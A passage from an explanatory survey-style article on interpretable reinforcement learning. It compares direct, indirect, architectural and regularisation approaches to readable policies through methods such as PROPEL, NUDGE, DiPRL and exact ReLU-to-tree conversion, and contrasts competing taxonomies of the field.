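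Some runs also got stuck for many generations. If all the conditions in a rule had the same sign, the network could learn to label every digit the same way, so that the rule always applied. This produced enough correct answers that evolution kept selecting the faulty system.

Readable policies don't always need more computation. On the humanoid, the median run of random search reached a return of 6,000 in 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, while a popular method for training neural policies took about a day on what was then modern hardware. ProRL's scheduling programs also took less time to train than the network they outperformed. Distillation, by contrast, always requires computation on top of training the teacher, although it needs little if a suitable network already exists.

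Exact tree search can be much more expensive, but unlike ordinary training, it also limits how much better another tree could be.

### The four families compared

The table summarises the evidence for each family. The losses come from different tasks and different baselines, so they can't rank the families.

| Family | Typical loss of return | Guarantee of readability | Scale reached | Quality of evidence |
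|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Little or none on many small tasks, but large for trees on Lunar Lander and linear policies on HalfCheetah. Recent programs often beat standard networks. | The designer can fix the form and size in advance, but not whether names and inputs are meaningful. | Humanoid robots with linear policies, StarCraft battles with programs | Optimality proofs for small problems and mazes, and 100 training runs per robot for linear policies. Few studies with people. |
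| Indirect | Little on most small tasks and about half on some running robots. Students sometimes beat weak teachers. | The same as for direct methods, but a close copy may need thousands of nodes. | A 14-substation power grid, teams of seven drones, Atari from object lists | About 40,000 policies in one study, but with machine measurements of readability and little data on Atari. |
| Architectural | Little for concept-based agents with accurate object lists, but large in Boxing with a learned detector. | Only the structured part is readable, and concept names can be misleading. | Atari games, block problems with 50 blocks | Useful tests that hide or remove objects, but on few games and often with concepts that people selected. |
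| Regularisation | About 1% to 13% for modular networks on small grid worlds | None, because training can still produce an unreadable network. | Small grid worlds and Pong | Very few reinforcement learning experiments. The main tests of tree regularisation were in supervised learning. |

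## Do the four families cover the methods without overlap?

The four families can overlap because they classify methods in two different ways. "Direct" and "indirect" describe whether a policy becomes readable during the search for a good policy or after researchers have trained an unreadable one. "Architecture" and "regularisation" describe whether a designer constrains a network by fixing part of its wiring or by adding a penalty to its training objective. A method can therefore belong to one family from each pair. Glanois and colleagues hint at this when they introduce the families, writing that policies can be learned directly or indirectly, and that "in addition" architecture or regularisation can favour interpretability in deep reinforcement learning.

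A single pole-balancing agent could belong to three families. Its designer might make a network calculate the angle and angular velocity from a camera image (architecture), use an L1 penalty to limit what the final step depends on (regularisation), and then use VIPER to turn that step into a tree (indirect). SCoBots, the concept-based Atari agents, already combine the architectural and indirect routes.

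### Methods that use a teacher and also search for return

PROPEL, the method in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between improving a policy and making it readable:

1. Start with a program.
2. Keep the program fixed and train a neural network whose output, multiplied by a small number λ, is added to the program's. A policy gradient method adjusts the network to improve the combined policy.
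3. Fit a new program to the combined policy by imitation, using DAgger.
4. Discard the network and repeat from step 2 with the new program.

Suppose the first program for the pole task sets the force on the cart to 50 × angle. When the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and swings back at 0.2 radians per second, the program pushes the cart right with 2.5 newtons. The network learns to correct this by adding −5 newtons, so the combined policy pushes left with 2.5 newtons. If the network makes similar corrections in other states, step 3 might produce the program 50 × angle + 25 × angular velocity, which gives the same −2.5 newtons without a network.

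Steps 2 and 3 are a small version of the indirect route, except that each round uses a new teacher that stays close to the current program. The paper describes VIPER and the program search NDPS as "degenerate versions" of PROPEL that fit a readable policy to a network only once. The survey nevertheless lists PROPEL under the direct approach, though it also calls it a promising way to combine the direct and indirect approaches.

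The paper reports tests of PROPEL on a car-racing simulator, with 25 training runs per track. The table shows the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. An entry of "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Driver | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 101 (40%) | Crashed (92%) |
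| VIPER | 84 (24%) | 111 (40%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL with trees | 78 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 236 (36%) |
| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 163 (40%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL with programs | 94 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 257 (16%) |

VIPER and NDPS crashed exactly as often as the network they imitated, which suggests they inherited its failures. PROPEL crashed less, but it started from the hand-written controller, which was slow and never crashed. When the researchers started it from neural policies instead, it also failed on several tracks. Some of its advantage may come from the safe starting point rather than the alternation.

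NUDGE, from Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues' *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), also uses a teacher without simply copying it. Unlike Jiang and Luo's method, it is designed to avoid listing every possible logic rule. It starts with very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and makes more specific ones by adding a condition, such as "and the enemy is close". It keeps the rules that agree best with the teacher, a trained network, and extends those again.

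To score a rule, NUDGE builds a policy from that rule alone and compares its action probabilities with the network's. Suppose the network assigns right, jump and left probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A rule for going right that assigns them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. A rule that assigns 0.6 to jump and 0.2 to each of the other actions scores 0.24. NUDGE adds up these scores over many recorded states and divides the total by how often the rule's conditions hold, because a vague rule would otherwise score well just by applying often.

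The method is indirect up to this point. NUDGE then gives the selected rules random weights and trains those weights to maximise return, which is a direct search within a readable class. Both stages improve performance. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, the average return was 5.66 with trained weights and 0.51 with every weight fixed at 1. Without the network's guidance, the agents did worse in all three of the researchers' logic games, despite having 30 rules instead of 6 in one game and 40 instead of 8 in another.

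### Methods that put readable parts inside a trainable system

In *BlendRL* (2024), a neural policy acts on the screen image and a logic policy acts on a list of objects. Each produces a probability for every action, and a blending module mixes these probabilities. If the logic policy gives "left" a probability of 0.1, the neural policy gives it 0.8, and the module gives the neural policy a weight of 0.7, the agent goes left with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

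The logic policy alone belongs to the kind of readable class that direct methods search. The whole agent fits better under architecture, because its structure shows where the rules enter but not why the neural part favours left. In this state, the rules strongly favour another action, but the neural part outweighs them. How much of the agent is readable therefore varies by state, which a family label can't show.

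*DiPRL*, a 2026 method, meets the definitions of three of the four families. Like a soft decision tree, it replaces a readable policy with a smooth version that gradients can train. The smooth version covers many program shapes because, at each point, the program can either take an action or test a condition and continue. Training adjusts the probabilities of these options and the numbers in the tests.

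Extracting a single program afterwards can badly damage the policy's performance. *DiPRL* compares its method with an earlier one, π-PRL, on a task where a four-legged robot must reach random goals. The two methods did about equally well for the first half of training. Then π-PRL extracted its most probable program, and its return dropped suddenly and didn't recover in the second half.

DiPRL therefore penalises uncertainty about the program's shape while training is still going on. If the possible shapes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

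H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose a bare action and an if-else statement each have probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69, and extracting either one discards half of the probability. If training moves the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 and extraction discards only 1%. For entropy H, the discarded share is at most 1 − e^(−H), which is never more than H. The return lost also depends on how much better the discarded parts were than those kept. The entropy covers only the program's shape, so it doesn't measure how sharply the program's tests switch between branches.

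The designer sets a small positive target for H, because demanding zero from the start could fix the program before training has explored useful branches. On cart pole, the result was a single if-else statement with the maximum return of 500:

Push left if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0; otherwise push right.

The method is direct because it searches over programs to maximise return, without a teacher. The smooth version is an architectural constraint, and the entropy term is a regulariser. Unlike with the penalties discussed earlier, the result is guaranteed to be a program, because the last step always extracts one.

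### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

Some networks are equivalent to decision trees. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, use networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which calculate a weighted sum z and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which sums are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a tree can test the units one after another and finish with a linear formula.

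Here is a pole-balancing network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, angle + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, angular velocity + 0.3)

output = h₁ + 0.5 × h₂ − 0.25

It pushes right if the output is positive and left otherwise. The equivalent tree first tests whether angle + 0.1 > 0, then whether angular velocity + 0.3 > 0, and has four leaves:

| First test | Second test | Push right if |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | angle + 0.5 × angular velocity > 0 |
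| Yes | No | angle − 0.15 > 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × angular velocity − 0.1 > 0 |
| No | No | Never |

In the usual example state, with an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.2, both tests give "yes" and the formula gives −0.05, so the tree pushes left. The network's output is also 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.05. The tree and the network agree in every state, and Orfanos and Lelis prove that this holds for any fully connected ReLU network with a single output of the usual kinds.

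With more layers, the tests become oblique, because a unit in the second layer depends on a weighted sum of units in the first. Every path through the tree needs one test per hidden unit, so the pole network with two hidden layers of 64 units would become a tree with 128 tests per path and up to 2¹²⁸ leaves, though many might be unreachable. Orfanos and Lelis therefore keep the policy network small and use a large network only as the critic. They report that the resulting programs were at least competitive with those from specialised program-learning algorithms, and often far better.

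This method is indirect by timing, since the network comes before the tree. But the tree represents exactly the same policy as the network, without imitation, and Orfanos and Lelis describe the method as obtaining a program directly. The survey's treatment of CUSTARD supports their description, because it lists CUSTARD as direct even though its tree is also an exact copy of a trained network.

An L1 penalty would add regularisation. If the first unit also contained a term of 0.02 × position, the penalty might drive that weight to zero, removing position from the first test. The tree would still have two tests per path unless a whole unit became constant. In deeper layers, an input disappears from a test only if its contributions through all the earlier units vanish or cancel out. The penalty therefore shortens the tests more readily than it shrinks the tree.

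### Boundaries that depend on the researcher

Different papers can place a method in different families even when it doesn't combine routes. The survey lists Jiang and Luo's rule learner as direct because its policy consists of logic rules. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) lists it under architectural inductive bias because the reasoning takes place inside a trainable network. The survey and the 2021 paper appeared in the same year and have four authors in common.

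Ma and colleagues' own method shows why the choice is hard. It stores each relation between objects as a table and multiplies tables to follow chains of relations. For example, it can combine "the player is at the ladder" with "a path leads from the ladder to the key" to connect the player to the key. Attention weights determine which relations it uses at each step, and the researchers extract rules from the relations with the largest weights. But a small neural network then turns the results into Q-values, and the rules leave out this step, so a reader can't always use them to predict the action.

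The survey also lists Neural Logic Machines as architectural and Differentiable Logic Machines as direct, although the two share the same wiring. It separates them because a Differentiable Logic Machine can end up as a logic program, so the classification here depends on what a reader can extract from the trained network.

Limits and penalties can also be equivalent. The PROPEL paper points out that researchers can constrain a policy either by restricting its class or by adding a cost, and that in some cases these are duals, two formulations of one problem. In the earlier example of a complicated pole-balancing network (return 500, complexity 6) and a simple one (495 and 2), a penalty of 2 per unit of complexity selected the simple network, and a complexity limit of 2 would do the same. But not every limit has an equivalent penalty. A third network (497 and 4) would win under a limit of 4.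 It beats the simple network only if the penalty is below 1, and the complicated network only if the penalty is above 1.5, so no penalty selects it.

### Other ways to divide the field

The most common alternative to the four families divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc. Ma and colleagues count direct, architectural and imitation methods as intrinsic, so this division merges at least three of the four families. But it separates two kinds of result within regularisation. A Pong network with 37 parameters might itself be readable, while tree regularisation usually leaves a large network in control and provides a tree that explains it.

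Researchers disagree about where VIPER belongs in this scheme. Ma and colleagues class it as intrinsic because the tree can be read without further explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a post-hoc conversion that produces a surrogate for the network. NUDGE is both intrinsic and post-hoc, since its rules are readable and its designers also use gradients to show which conditions mattered most for a particular action.

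Milani, Topin and colleagues' main classification has three categories, based on what a person wants to know:

- Feature importance: which parts of the current state led to this action?
- Learning process and decision process: which training experiences, or which parts of the task, led to this behaviour?
- Policy level: what does the agent do over the long term?

The second category includes methods that split the reward into parts. Suppose a pole-balancing agent earns separate rewards for staying upright and for staying near the centre. If pushing left is worth 40 for staying upright and 10 for staying near the centre, and pushing right is worth 45 and 2, the agent pushes left (50 against 47), and a reader can see that the centre reward decided it. None of the four families covers this kind of information, though Glanois and colleagues discuss readable rewards elsewhere in their survey.

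This classification also splits the indirect family. VIPER's trees come under feature importance, while the Moore machines that Koul and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks come under policy level. It puts directly trained trees, converted trees, attention maps and heat maps in the same category, so a policy that a person can read in full is grouped with a picture that only highlights parts of an image.

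Léo Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in a journal in October 2026, covers more than 250 papers and classifies methods by what they explain and how. A method can explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Saulières puts readable policies in the whole-policy category because the explanation of each action follows from the policy. The next level of the classification separates policies that are "inherently understandable" from surrogate models. The table compares this classification with the four families.

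| Method | Glanois and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues' trees | Direct | Inherently understandable |
| Jiang and Luo's logic rules | Direct | Inherently understandable |
| Neural Logic Machines | Architectural | Inherently understandable |
| NerveNet | Architectural | Inherently understandable |
| PROPEL | Direct | Surrogate |
| VIPER | Indirect | Surrogate |
| Koul and colleagues' Moore machines | Indirect | Surrogate |

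Saulières distinguishes explaining a policy from explaining an episode or an action, a distinction the four families don't attempt. But the category "inherently understandable" includes both small trees and networks whose internal numbers have no names. The label seems too generous for NerveNet and Neural Logic Machines, since researchers still had to use plots or videos to work out what those networks were doing. The surrogate category also includes both trees that replace a network and trees that only explain one, which Glanois and colleagues insist on distinguishing.

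The four families have no clear place for hierarchical policies, which choose among lower-level skills as the submarine agent does. These policies are the largest group in Saulières's "inherently understandable" category, with 20 of 54 papers, although only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability. Glanois and colleagues discuss hierarchical methods mainly under readable inputs, outside the four families, and note that these methods tend to neglect the readability of individual actions.

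### Two opposite meanings of "direct"

In the survey by Glanois and colleagues, a direct method searches among readable policies and doesn't need to explain a network. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Poupart and co-authors use "direct interpretability" to mean nearly the opposite, studying a trained network as it is with post-hoc methods such as heat maps. They argue that converting whole policies with DAgger or VIPER scales poorly to complex models. Milani, Topin and colleagues use the word similarly when they say that some methods "directly generate" explanations, meaning that these methods leave the unreadable policy in place.

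A search for "direct" methods will therefore find both kinds of work. Readers can tell them apart by what controls the agent at the end, which is a readable policy in the survey's sense of "direct" and the original network in the other sense.

### Classifying by main contribution

Glanois and colleagues write that the boundaries between their categories aren't completely sharp and that some work could belong to several. They usually discuss each method once, according to its most salient contribution. They make these remarks about the division into inputs, models and decision-making, but they apply equally well to the four families.

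This is a reasonable way to organise a survey, because each method appears only once. It is less suitable for comparing results. The same PROPEL lap times count in favour of direct methods in one survey and in favour of surrogates in another. For such comparisons, it is safer to state how a method was trained and how its form was constrained. DiPRL, for example, is a direct search for a program through a smooth architecture with an entropy penalty, and each of these features can be tested by removing it.
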